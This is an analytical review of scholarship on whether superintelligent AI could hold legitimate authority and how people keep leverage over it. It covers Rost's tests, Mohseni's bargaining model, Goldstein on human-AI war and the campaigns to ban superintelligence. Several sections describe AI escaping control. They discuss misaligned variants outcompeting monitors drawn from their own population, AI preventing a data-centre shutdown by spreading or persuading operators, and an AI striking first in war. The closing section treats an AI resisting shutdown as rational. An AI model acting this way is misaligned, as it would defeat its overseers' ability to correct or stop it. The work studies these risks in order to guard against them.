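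Non-domination is hard to secure even with the European Commission, which is unelected. Member states, the European Parliament and the courts can check it, but some scholars argue that the EU still lacks effective political opposition. Rost argues that these checks depend on people who can tell when the Commission has exceeded its powers.

The EU's yellow card procedure shows how hard it is to keep a higher authority within its limits. If national parliaments holding a third of the allocated votes object that a proposal belongs at a lower level, the Commission must review it but may still proceed. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments. An AI authority that performed well would be even harder to limit. Legislatures might hand it more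 tasks, it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards, and problems that cross the boundaries of its role would give it grounds to expand.

Rost's last test is resilience. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, governments added layers of oversight but largely kept the structure of regulation that had failed in many places at once. Rost takes this as a reason to plan for an AI authority's failure before creating one.

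### Why a central bank's checks would fail together

Central banks best illustrate Rost's argument. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy now and leave the inflation for later, so many democracies let an independent bank set interest rates. The bank is still accountable because it publishes minutes and holds press conferences (transparency), its leaders testify before the legislature (answerability), and elected politicians decide who runs it (sanctionability).

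Suppose a central bank has an inflation target of 2 percent and inflation reaches 5 percent. The bank's minutes are vague, so transparency is weak. A legislative committee summons the governor, who blames energy prices. The committee's economists check the figures and find that energy explains only half of the overshoot. When the governor's term ends, the government appoints someone else. Legislative scrutiny and the power of appointment still work as checks despite the vague minutes.

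Now suppose a radically superior AI system sets interest rates, and inflation again reaches 5 percent. The system publishes every calculation, but the committee's economists can't follow them. It reports that any other policy would have led to 8 percent inflation or a deep recession, and nobody has a model good enough to test the claim. The legislature can still vote to replace the system, but it can't tell whether the system was incompetent or prevented something worse. It couldn't judge the replacement either. All three checks have failed because the overseers can't evaluate performance for themselves.

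Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checks misses a serious error one time in five. If the checks are independent, all three miss the error only 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125 of the time. If all three fail only in the cases where the overseers cannot judge the evidence, they miss it one time in five, so three checks are no safer than one.

In Rost's view, his wider tests also depend on people's independent judgement. Legitimacy requires people to understand the system's reasons, accountability requires them to evaluate its performance, and non-domination requires them to contest its decisions. He therefore expects all three to weaken if that judgement weakens.

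The central bank is a slightly awkward example for Rost, because shoppers notice inflation whether or not they understand monetary policy, and voters could remove a system that missed its target for years. He suggests restricting AI authority to areas where people can assess outcomes, but warns that a superior system could anticipate and influence the measures people use. His argument seems strongest where results take decades to appear, or where success means nothing happened, as in preventing a war.

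### When a gap becomes radical

Rost distinguishes bounded gaps from radical ones but gives no number for the point at which a gap becomes radical. That threshold depends on what the overseers can judge, so the same system might be radically superior to a town council but not to a national regulator with its own experts and software. Better tools could also turn a radical gap back into a bounded one, and researchers are testing how well weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems.

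Rost also separates opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people lack access to it or the tools to interpret it. COMPAS was opaque because its developer claimed trade secrecy, although the program was a simple statistical model. Reasoning is incomprehensible when people could not follow it even with complete access. A judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult, but a patient reader can follow it. Rost thinks a superintelligent system's reasoning might be incomprehensible to any person, and that only incomprehensibility would make its authority illegitimate in a way that engineering cannot fix.

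He argues that a system forced to reason only in ways people can follow would lose the advantage that justified using it. This seems hasty, because finding an answer is often harder than checking one. A mathematician can verify a proof she could never have discovered. Similarly, a system might reach a policy by steps nobody understands and then offer a separate justification that people can test. This would preserve some of the advantage, but it would not always work, since many policies depend on predictions that no one can check in advance.

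Rost sorts the failures by what it would take to fix them:

- Contingent failures depend on current technical limits. He puts accountability and corrigibility here, because better interpretability tools and reliable ways to constrain a system might solve them.
- Design-tractable failures would persist in any version of the arrangement he describes, but new institutions might address them. Subsidiarity and resilience belong here. Courts could enforce the limits of a mandate, for example.
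- Theory-requiring failures are those for which political theory has no answer yet. Legitimacy and non-domination are in this group, since nobody has explained what a public justification would be if the public could not understand it, or what it would mean to contest a decision that one cannot assess.

Rost concludes that four of the six tests reveal structural failures, but his division between structural and contingent failures is less settled than that result suggests. He concedes that the legitimacy problem would become contingent if a system's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque. He also admits that calling accountability contingent may understate how structural the problem would be if its checks failed together.

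### People already live under stronger institutions

Critics can point out that large asymmetries of power and information are already common. Most citizens could not assess a central bank's forecasts or a tax authority's computer models, and a bank has far more power and information than an ordinary borrower, whether or not it uses AI. If such gaps made authority illegitimate, very little government would be legitimate.

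Rost replies that these gaps are bounded. A voter who cannot judge monetary policy can rely on legislators, who can rely on staff economists, so someone on the public's side can check the policy. Nobody could do that checking for a radically superior AI system. Hamilton gives a different answer about the media. He accepts that newspapers and television may also dominate people, and says only that older domination does not excuse a new kind.

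Rost's answer is persuasive, but it narrows the argument considerably. A gap between one user and one system is no longer enough to justify regulation, because the user may have the help of capable regulators, courts and experts. The argument would not cover the lender's negotiating system as long as a regulator could examine how it treats applicants, though the system might still need regulation on other grounds.

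### A verdict built into the test

Rost takes his tests largely from democratic and republican theory, which requires rulers to give reasons that people can understand and challenge. He applies these tests to a system he defines as exceeding every human institution, so it is unsurprising that the system fails them.

He replies that the tests give varied results for human institutions, whereas a rigged test would have failed them all. For instance, central banks largely pass on accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. He is also open about his democratic commitments and asks whether each failure is the fault of the system or the theory.

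The varied results show that the tests can tell human institutions apart, but not that a superintelligent system could have passed. Part of the result follows from the definitions, because Rost calls a gap radical when it undermines the checks that work under smaller gaps. The remaining claim is that if overseers ever face such a gap, they cannot give the system authority and also keep the democratic requirement that people be able to judge those who govern them. Rost accepts that someone could drop that requirement, but they would then need another basis for legitimacy, perhaps outcomes alone.

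### Authority that produces good results

On the philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient who does not understand pharmacology can still have good reason to follow a prescription from a doctor with a good record. Instrumentalists go further and judge political institutions by whether they produce just outcomes. If an AI system reliably prevented famines, both views could support giving it some authority.

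Rost calls the instrumentalist argument the strongest case for AI governance, but replies that both views still need an independent judge of the results. To evaluate a record, people must estimate what would have happened otherwise, and a powerful system may change the world so much that they have nothing to compare it with. They must also choose what to measure, and the system may understand better than they do whether a measure captures what they care about. Checking the choice of measure would then require the abilities that people lack.

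In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow by questioning whether people should want complete freedom from domination. He imagines humanity, corrupted by luxury, preparing to attack alien civilisations. In one version, the attack goes ahead because a friendly AI cannot act against human interests. In the other, the AI can do so and stops the attack. Luck argues that the second future is better, even though the AI dominates people in it. Parents also dominate their children, and most people think they should. He concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, which is compatible with a superior power that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

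Luck's argument is a good answer to anyone who treats domination as the worst possible outcome. But it gives people no way to recognise the right kind of superior, and Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be one. The comparison with parents supports his argument less than it seems to, because other adults can see how parents behave and courts can remove a child from a dangerous home. His argument and Raz's are stronger when the gap between people and AI is smaller, because governments already judge central banks and public health agencies by their records and could probably judge many AI systems the same way.

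### Systems without intentions

In Pettit's theory only an agent can dominate, so a flood restricts people's choices without dominating them. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) argues that automated systems have no wills or intentions either, so replacing officials with software can make people freer. Its example is a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The standard is vague and the authorities often defer to the officer, so citizens depend on his will. Software that applied a fixed rule would not be swayed by moods or by how polite people were.

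Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge that software can carry out the will of whoever installs it. Their example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. If citizens have no influence over the bank's officials, customers cannot contest the decisions, and the criteria are not ones that everybody could accept, the algorithm carries out the bankers' wishes. They conclude that automation reduces domination only if the public's representatives control it, people can appeal its decisions, and its decisions are based only on reasons that all can accept.

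With those conditions, their position is closer to Rost's than it first appears, because appeals and public control both require someone who can judge the system. The objection also fits rule-following software better than systems that choose their own means to a goal. Whether those systems have intentions is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) also lists who or what can dominate among the main disagreements about domination, and some republicans hold that social structures can dominate people without any individual dominator. *The Digital Gorilla* avoids the question of intentions by using a practical test. It counts an AI system as an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it and treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. A loan applicant may be in that position whether or not the system has intentions.

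### Remedies short of exclusion

As an alternative to keeping AI out of government, Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different objectives could check one another. If one system proposed a policy and another, built to look for faults, found a serious risk, officials would at least know they had reason to delay. This would reduce dependence on a single system, and Rost thinks it might also help with non-domination.

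Such checks work only if the systems do not all make the same mistakes. *The Digital Gorilla* mentions research suggesting that language models may develop similar internal representations despite differences in architecture and training, although it leaves open how later training affects their behaviour. Officials would also need some way to decide which system was right. A rule that any serious disagreement stops a policy would require no technical judgement, but it would be of little use in an emergency, when waiting can be more dangerous than acting.

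*The Digital Gorilla* proposes a broader remedy, which is to rebalance power across society. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and businesses, and traces how each holds economic, informational, narrative, legal and physical power. The four would check one another in a structure that borrows from federalism and the separation of powers and spreads authority over many centres. The paper argues that an AI system only borrows its legitimacy from the people and institutions that rely on it, so oversight bodies, audits and ways to contest decisions must keep connecting its outputs to human justification.

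Two British cases in the article illustrate the risks of giving AI authority over people. A fraud-detection system at the Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged around 200,000 benefit claims, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest the results because staff relied on them too. In 2020 the government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government returned to teachers' assessments.

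The students won because they, their parents and their teachers could see that the grades were unfair, even though few of them could have explained the algorithm. In Rost's terms, the gap was bounded. The benefit claimants mainly needed an appeal that did not depend on the same software. Rebalancing suits problems like these, but it would do less against a radically superior system, because people, the state and businesses can act as checks only if someone among them can tell when the system has gone wrong.

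## The case for restraining AI while people still have leverage

People might see that an AI system had gone wrong and still be unable to do anything about it. Some analysts therefore think people are safe around a more capable party only while they have leverage over it. They expect that as AI improves, it will depend on people less and people will be less able to harm it. If so, people should restrain AI while they still have the leverage to do it.

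### Gorillas and horses

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called a version of this worry the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line. Few people wish gorillas harm, but whether gorillas survive now depends on human decisions about forests and mines, in which gorillas have no say. Russell asks whether people could keep their autonomy beside machines much more intelligent than they are. He hopes to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore accept correction.

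Horses are a closer parallel than gorillas, which never had any leverage to lose and so give little guidance about when to act. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. This happened without anyone turning against the animals, whose owners had fed and bred them because they were useful. Unlike horses, people can see the replacement coming and can still refuse to build it.

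### Why states and markets serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about human institutions. A consumer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas gain by supplying it, and she has money to pay them mainly because she works too. Workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. States have also depended on people for taxes, soldiers and administrators. Governments have a reason to build schools when they need educated workers and to extend political rights when they need motivated soldiers.

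People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' need for people may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern society without it. If AI replaced most human work, both kinds of influence would weaken. A strike by workers whom software can replace costs the employer little, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

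People can lose their leverage even if no AI system seeks power. A firm that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and the winning firm can spend its profits on influencing regulators. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. They add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent either outcome, because the designers face the same competitive pressure.

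The evidence for this is historical and indirect. Oil-rich states offer a partial test, and Mohseni cites research finding that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on their taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast some of the dependence that shaped them. Norway still needs most Norwegians to work, however, so it cannot show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

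### Why a bargain between people and AI might fail

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without a fight. Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, asks how likely a fight would be. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, hold goals that conflict with people's, and can reason strategically. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because a party that can win with almost no effort or losses has no reason to bargain.

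He starts from a standard model in which war is a costly lottery. Suppose people and AI systems dispute resources worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20. Each side can then expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. Because war always destroys something, such a split exists whenever the two sides agree about their chances. Political scientists mostly explain actual wars by two obstacles to such a deal.

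One is an information failure, in which the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the winner of a fight would end up with 80. If people put their own chance of winning at 80 percent and the AI side puts its own at 60 percent, people expect 64 from fighting and the AI side expects 48. Those add up to 112, which is more than there is to divide, so no split satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely between people and AI. Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks can't be converted into a chance of victory, and the two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from. They might also analyse the same evidence differently, and people who regard AI as a docile tool may not take seriously the possibility of losing.

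War can also result from a commitment problem, where both sides would prefer a deal but one can't trust the other to keep it. Suppose victory is worth 80, and people would win 70 percent of the time today but only 20 percent in ten years. Fighting now is worth 56 to them, and fighting later is worth 16. The AI side might offer them 60 today, but in ten years it could reopen the deal, and people would have to accept anything above 16. People who foresee this may prefer to fight now, and the AI side may foresee that and strike first. Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop a rival before it grew stronger.

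Two sides can often adjust to a slow shift in power by renegotiating at each step. Goldstein expects AI to bring fast and sudden shifts, because developers keep adding computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Some compromises would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would immediately weaken an AI system, while gaining a limited right to improve itself would make it somewhat stronger.

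A war between people and AI systems might also be harder to contain than a war between people. Human enemies often spare each other's cities or refrain from using poison gas because each has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

Goldstein's analogy with rival states leaves out an advantage people have for now. Developers can run thousands of tests on copies of an AI system and then retrain it, while a state can't do this with an enemy army. His argument also depends on AI systems acting together on a large scale. He describes ways this could happen but doesn't show that any of them is likely.

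He recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and limits on using AI to improve AI, along with trade and political rights for AI systems. His analysis suggests that a cap would be safest early, because capping systems already strong enough to resist would be the kind of threat that makes a rising power strike first.

### Better than fighting, worse than before

Avoiding a war would not by itself make people better off. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for "protection" is better off than if she refused and the gang burned down her shop. The arrangement is peaceful and both sides accept it, but she would have been better off if the gang had never come to her street.

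Mohseni builds his model on this distinction. The *disagreement point* is what each party is left with if they reach no agreement, which for the shopkeeper is a burned shop. The *baseline* is how each party would do without the other, which for people means life before AI. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point. People who say that humans and AI will always benefit from cooperating are measuring the benefit against the baseline, which is a higher standard than the disagreement point whenever the other side can do harm.

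The model has two parties, the human population and all AI systems in use, which divide one unit of resources. It treats AI systems as if they had preferences, inferred from what they reliably do, and takes no position on their inner states. These are its quantities:

- *x* is people's share of the resources. The AI has the rest, 1 − *x*.
- *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. It was 1 before AI, and AI raises it.
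- κ (kappa) is the AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources.
- x̄ is the share people must receive to keep up the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI relies on.
- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if people receive less than x̄. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it loses nothing.
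- δ (delta) is the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails.
- γ (gamma) is the cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity.
- *p* is the AI's bargaining power between 0 and 1, which covers advantages such as patience and speed.
- α (alpha) is the AI's alignment, the weight it gives to people's payoff rather than its own goal.

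The payoffs are then:

people's payoff = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

AI's output = κ(1 − *x*) if *x* is at least x̄, and θκ(1 − *x*) if it is less

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × AI's output + α × people's payoff

Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Their disagreement point is (1 − δ) × 0.63. The AI's baseline is its payoff with all the resources and no help from people, and its disagreement point is that payoff minus γκ. The two sides settle on the share that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points, with people's gain raised to the power 1 − *p* and the AI's to the power *p*, so a higher *p* favours the AI.

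### When exchange stops protecting people

Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands (*s* = 5), x̄ is 0.1, and the AI gives no weight to people's interests (α = 0). People now need a 0.2 share of the resources to match their pre-AI payoff, since 5 × 0.2 = 1.

An unaligned AI will give up resources only to keep its own productivity. It produces θκ without people's cooperation and κ(1 − *x*) with it, so it will accept any share *x* below 1 − θ. People therefore gain from exchange only if 1 − θ is more than 0.2, so θ must be below 0.8. At θ = 0.7 the AI would accept shares up to 0.3, which leaves room for a deal that benefits both sides, but at θ = 0.85 it would give up at most 0.15, which is too little for people to gain.

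Capability does not appear in this condition. If θ is 0.85 and κ is 1, the AI gets 0.85 by working alone and 0.80 if it gives people the share they need. If κ is 100, it gets 85 and 80. It refuses in both cases because it gets more alone. In the model, people have more room for a good bargain with a hugely capable AI that cannot run its own power stations than with a modestly capable one that can.

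People may not get a good bargain even when one is possible. Suppose θ is 0.3, so that the AI would lose 70 percent of its productivity without people, and δ is 0.5. With equal bargaining power, people receive a share of about 0.30 and a payoff of about 0.77, compared with 0.63 before AI. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, their share falls to 0.1, just enough to keep them working, and their payoff falls to 0.39. They are then about 38 percent worse off than before AI, even though the AI still depends heavily on them. Mohseni follows one illustrative path on which the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, and exchange stops protecting people when θ is only about 0.34.

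People's other source of leverage is the losses they can impose on the AI. With γ included, a share can be acceptable to the AI and leave people above their baseline only if 1 − θ + γ exceeds the share they need. Suppose the AI is fully independent and people could destroy 3 units of its output. At κ = 10, γ is 0.3, which is above the 0.2 they need and could protect them. At κ = 100, the same damage makes γ only 0.03, which is too little to protect them. Even at κ = 10, the relationship would not be a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

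### How much alignment would replace leverage

Once the AI is fully independent and people cannot hurt it, only alignment can keep them above their baseline. An AI with full bargaining power gives people more resources as long as it values their extra payoff above its own lost output. At the share of 0.2, an extra unit of resources raises people's payoff at a rate of 5e^(−1), about 1.84, while the AI loses κ. The alignment required is therefore κ / (κ + 1.84). The paper also gives a minimum that holds however the two sides bargain, which here is 0.2κ / (0.2κ + 0.63).

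| AI capability κ | Alignment required at full AI bargaining power | Minimum under any bargaining rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Mohseni warns that a value of α makes sense only relative to the units chosen for the two payoffs. If someone measured the AI's output in units ten times as large, the system in the middle row would have a κ of 1, and its required alignment would be 0.35 instead of 0.84. So nobody could test a real AI system and conclude that its alignment of 0.9 was enough. Mohseni relies only on the trend. With any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, provided that the AI's goal is insatiable. A goal is insatiable in his sense if the value the AI gets from extra resources grows without limit compared with the value people get from them.

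### Why people may halt a change that could benefit both sides

Goldstein's commitment problem returns when an AI goes from dependent to independent. In a two-period version of the model, people and the AI first strike a bargain. People can then either halt development and keep the bargain's terms, or let development continue and bargain again under new conditions.

In the bargain where people have a share of 0.30 and a payoff of 0.77, the AI's output is about 0.70 if κ is 1. The next generation of AI would raise κ to 10 and make resources in human hands twice as productive, so that *s* is 10. But θ would rise to 0.8, and the AI would have almost all the bargaining power. People would then get a share of 0.1 and a payoff of 0.63, less than they have now, so they halt development. A share of 0.16 would have left both sides better off, with payoffs of 0.80 for people and 8.4 for the AI. But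 the AI cannot credibly promise that share, because once it is stronger it will have no reason to give people more than 0.1.

Mohseni proves that a binding promise made in the first period would prevent all such wasteful halts. He also proves that if people would halt at given levels of later AI independence, bargaining power and losses from conflict, they would also halt at any higher levels where the two sides could still agree. High alignment also prevents wasteful halts, but moderate alignment can make the problem worse. In his numerical example, people halted wastefully in 65 percent of the possible futures he tried with an unaligned AI and in 86 percent with an alignment of 0.8. The better-aligned AI gave people such good terms in the first period that they had more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappeared only above an alignment of about 0.995.

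Halting AI development may be people's best choice, but they would give up benefits that a trustworthy promise from the AI could have secured. Such a promise needs an enforcer that a future AI cannot outwit, and the AI will have less reason to agree to one as its bargaining power grows. Mohseni therefore thinks commitment devices are most likely to work if people build them while they can still halt development.

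### Competition among AI systems

So far the AI has been a single party with a fixed character, but in practice developers copy, modify and retire systems. Mohseni supposes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share of the resources, say 0.2, and keeps the other 0.8. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors may catch it and take away some of its resources.

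If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and remove 30 percent of the resources of each one caught, the expected penalty is 0.15. Misaligned variants then keep 0.85 on average, more than the aligned ones, so a few of them can grow to replace the aligned ones. If the monitors instead remove 60 percent, the expected penalty is 0.30, and misaligned variants keep 0.70, less than the aligned ones, and die out. In general, misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to people.

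The result changes if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, because monitoring then weakens as misaligned variants spread. If the expected penalty starts at 0.30, the tipping point is a misaligned share of 1 − 0.2/0.30, or one third. Misaligned variants die out below that share and take over above it. Monitoring that works well while misalignment is rare could therefore collapse if one bad year pushes the share past one third.

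The assumption that resource-hungry variants spread is less secure for today's systems. A model spreads because a company chooses to copy it, and the company usually chooses what customers will pay for. Mohseni's definition of a penalty covers a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it, and he compares this kind of selection by people to domestication. Misaligned variants would then win only if they escaped notice or if what pleased developers and customers differed from what was good for people in general. Both are possible, but the theorem does not show how common they are.

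### What Mohseni proves and what he assumes

The theorems establish what would happen if people lost their leverage, but not that they will lose it. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and the cost people can impose on it shrinks relative to its output. He also assumes that AI gains bargaining power and that people have more to lose if bargaining fails. He states that none of this is a result of the model.

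He expects AI to become independent of people because it may learn to do all human work and robots may take over the supply chain for computing. He allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on people might not end. AI can also be very capable and still depend on people for a time. A system that outperforms every mathematician still needs people to mine copper and repair transmission lines.

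The assumption about costs is the more doubtful one. It holds if people can do only a fixed amount of damage, such as the 3 units in the example. But cutting the power to a data centre stops everything that runs there, so the loss grows with the AI's output. That kind of leverage shrinks only if AI systems can prevent the cut, by spreading to places people cannot reach or by persuading operators to leave the power on. Whether they can is a question about control, and it cannot be answered from the size of κ.

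The claim that alignment must become almost perfect rests on a separate assumption, that the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. If the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, about 42 percent of combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999. If it did not, none required more than 0.9. He cautions that these figures reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Even an AI with modest goals may need some alignment, because people may value being able to correct it as well as the resources they receive. In that version of the model, the more likely people are to correct an AI, the more it needs to care about them, because correction sets back its own goal more.

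The claim that people would end up worse off than before AI also assumes that they lose something when bargaining fails. An AI that neither needed people nor took anything from them would end the mutualism but leave them as well off as they were before AI. Finally, most of the results treat all AI systems as one party. Rival companies run today's systems, which do not bargain as a bloc, and if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is the people who own it.

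The proofs are short enough for others to check. Mohseni discloses that he used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to help with the mathematics and drafting, and that he independently reviewed the arguments and proofs.

### What supporters of restraint ask for

The best-known demand predates Mohseni's paper. On 22 October 2025, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the appeal, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until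 most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures on the statement in its October 2025 newsletter. The statement's page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's online list of open letters gives 134,015, which may be a more recent count.

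The reasons in the statement go beyond the argument from leverage. They include economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and possible extinction, so someone could sign it without accepting Mohseni's model. Neither of the two conditions for ending the ban, public approval and scientific agreement that a system is controllable, concerns dependence or bargaining power. Meeting them would end the ban even if the system could run the economy without human workers, and the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could then begin with public approval.

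In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI research may soon be automated and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories want the option to slow down rather than a ban, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

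Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), objects that reaching superintelligence more slowly leads to the same outcome. His non-profit, ControlAI, has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. He also points to British MP Alex Sobel's bill, introduced in September, which would ban superintelligence in the UK and commit the country to seeking an international ban. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation with similar aims. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari went further and called for a pause on advanced AI as well as a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

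The two camps are closer than Miotti suggests, because a prohibition with conditions for lifting it is also a delay. Whether delay helps depends on how people use the time. Mohseni wants them to use it to verify alignment, enforce commitments and make AI goals satiable. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI #197* (2026), doubts that even alignment would be enough. He argues that once a superintelligence exists, people will face strong pressure to hand control to it, and the known alternatives may look worse. He thinks it makes little sense to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan for an aligned one.

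Mohseni wants governments to preserve people's ability to penalize AI systems and to choose monitors from outside the population of systems they monitor, but he does not ask for a ban. He advises against deciding to halt based on capability alone, partly because capable systems would then have a reason to hide what they can do. He would also treat control over computing as a question of who benefits, because only those who hold something the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage.

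His first recommendation is to track how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as what AI can do. This is because, in his model, exchange protects people for as long as AI depends on them, however capable it becomes. That would also suggest a restraint other than a ban on superintelligence. For example, a government could require human crews in chip plants and power stations even after machines could run them. The rule would make chips and power more expensive, and a country without it could undercut one that had it.

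## The case for trade and legal rights instead of restraint

Some writers on AI think trade and law could protect people better than restrictions that preserve people's leverage, because weak parties already live well beside strong ones under the right institutions. Germany invaded Luxembourg in 1914 and again in 1940. Germany is still far stronger, but the two countries now trade freely inside the European Union, and Luxembourg is one of the richest countries in Europe. The institutions changed much more than the gap in power did. These writers therefore don't see a gap in power between people and AI as a reason in itself for restriction. They disagree about how useful people must remain to AI for the arrangement to last.

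### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could still have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at every task, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it does best relative to the other things it could be doing. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from his deals.

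In Smith's main example, an AI can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by using the same computing power to work as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. If the AI sees the patient, its owner gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. The doctor therefore keeps her job even though the AI is five times as productive at it. Smith kept this example when he reposted the essay on his blog Noahpinion in 2026.

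Readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses and so keeps up the opportunity cost of using it for lesser ones. He thinks people in a rich enough society might readily pay $300 for a human haircut.

The argument needs something that limits AI without limiting people. Computing power does this because people don't run on chips, but energy limits both. Suppose the energy that goes into an hour of the doctor's food, heating and electricity could instead power $300 worth of AI work. If she produces only $200 worth in that hour, the AI's owners could outbid her for the energy she lives on. Smith accepts this exception, though he doubts that energy is the only bottleneck, since the cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little.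 But in the repost he describes his essay as a case for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need. This limit would be based on the resources AI uses rather than on how capable it is.

The principle of comparative advantage also implies little about pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, and that the market wage for much human work could fall below what a person needs to live. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle does not determine who receives the gains.

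Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something to what AI produces. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people will pay them enough only if they add more than the share of resources they need.

Human workers may not be paid the full value of their work. Suppose an AI needs copper for a data centre, and either of two mining towns can supply it all. If one town asks for more than it would get without a deal, the other can undercut it, so neither gains much however badly the AI needs the copper. Competition between AI systems for human workers pushes pay up, but only as far as the value the workers add.

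Some people would therefore do much better than others. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 percent of the population controls the chips and other supplies that AI depends on. Even without any alignment, this group stays above its pre-AI standard of living until AI could keep more than 92 percent of its productivity without people. Everyone else needs AI to have an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when AI could keep 50 percent. This is because the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose if bargaining fails. If they had the same bargaining power and potential losses as the 5 percent, they would need no alignment when AI could keep 50 percent.

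### Contract and property rights for AI systems

Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI might one day own its means of production. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would let AI systems own property as a safety measure. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers the same kind of AI as Goldstein's paper on war, one whose abilities are roughly human and whose goals conflict with people's.

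Under current law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company has good reason to shut it down. The system has good reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals once it is off. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. For people, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the system.

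| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

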